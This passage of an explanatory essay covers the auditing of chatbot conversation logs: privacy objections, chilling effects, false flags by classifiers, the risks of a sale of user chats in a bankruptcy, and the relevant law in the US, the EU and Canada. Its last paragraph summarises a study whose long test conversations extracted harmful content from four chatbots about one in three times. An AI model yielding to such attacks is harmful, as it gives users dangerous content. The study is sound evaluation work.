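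Unlike voluntary programmes, lawsuits can force an unwilling company to open its records. But they are slow and limited to the questions in dispute. The Times sued in December 2023 and received a usable sample more than two years later. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is harming people now needs another method.

### Objections to scanning

Some people object to auditing itself, even when the results are well protected. Many users confide in a chatbot as they would in a diary or a doctor, and they may not want anything to read those conversations for signs of wrongdoing. An auditor model can read all of them, while human reviewers could read only a tiny share.

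Developers reply that this is the more private option, because no person sees most of the text. Tamkin and colleagues concede that users may find their system invasive and that similar tools could be misused to violate civil liberties. They point to strict limits on access, short summaries instead of full conversations, and a decision not to support analysis by location. They also published the method instead of using it secretly. These are sensible precautions, but most are company policies, which a new owner or a government could change. Users also have little reason to feel reassured that no person reads their conversations if a label can lead to a ban or a visit from the police.

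People who know they are being watched may stop asking questions. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Chatbot users might react the same way. That would be worst for people like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist. An auditor might have found her messages, but she might not have written them if she had known they would be reviewed.

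False reports can do lasting damage. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Google's software had flagged photographs a father had taken of his young son's groin for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Anthropic's chat classifiers have also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does.

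Anthropic says it doesn't automatically punish users based on Clio's groups. At OpenAI, trained staff review cases before the company refers a user to the police. Human review should prevent the more obvious errors, such as the one about swords. The father's case suggests that users also need a way to appeal to someone willing to reverse the company's first decision.

Logs can also remain after the company that promised to protect them fails. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the objections that followed. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced that the buyer will receive user data, except that of users under 18.

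Auditing makes such a sale more dangerous because a database that labels users as suicidal or delusional is easier to search than millions of conversations. A company should store these labels separately from names and accounts, and delete them once it has finished the count or closed the case. Some safety work requires keeping a link to the account for longer, unlike a monthly count of flattering replies.

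### What the law requires

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but it doesn't require them to search for it. It also imposes no general duty to review chatbot logs or to let an outsider audit them.

California has gone further with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They can hardly meet the first requirement without software that reads messages, but the law doesn't require them to publish that software's error rates. Another California law, SB 53, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it is aimed at catastrophic dangers, so the pharmacy's advice about ibuprofen wouldn't qualify.

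Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six of the largest American developers had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary, and the companies won't necessarily give the auditors users' conversations.

European law does more to restrict log review than to require it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for analysing personal conversations and must not use more data than its purpose requires. Health data gets extra protection, which complicates auditing because an auditor model that labels a user as possibly psychotic may have produced new health data about them.

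The EU's AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to keep automatic records, generally for at least six months. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most general chatbots won't count as high-risk unless a company uses them for something like hiring. Developers of the most powerful general models already have to report serious incidents.

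The EU's Digital Services Act is a better model for outside checking. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits every year, and it lets approved researchers request data that isn't public. These rules cover a chatbot only if it belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated. Extending them to the largest chatbots would give researchers a right to request data without the invitation that Anthropic's partners needed.

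Canadian federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require it to. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes it as the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots.

Steel and colleagues had no access to logs, so they tested four popular chatbots with long conversations of their own. About one in three attempts to obtain harmful content succeeded, and the same attack could work up to 40 times as often on one product as on another. Tests like these can compare chatbots without reading anyone's private messages, but a regulator would still need the companies' logs to learn how often real users receive such content.
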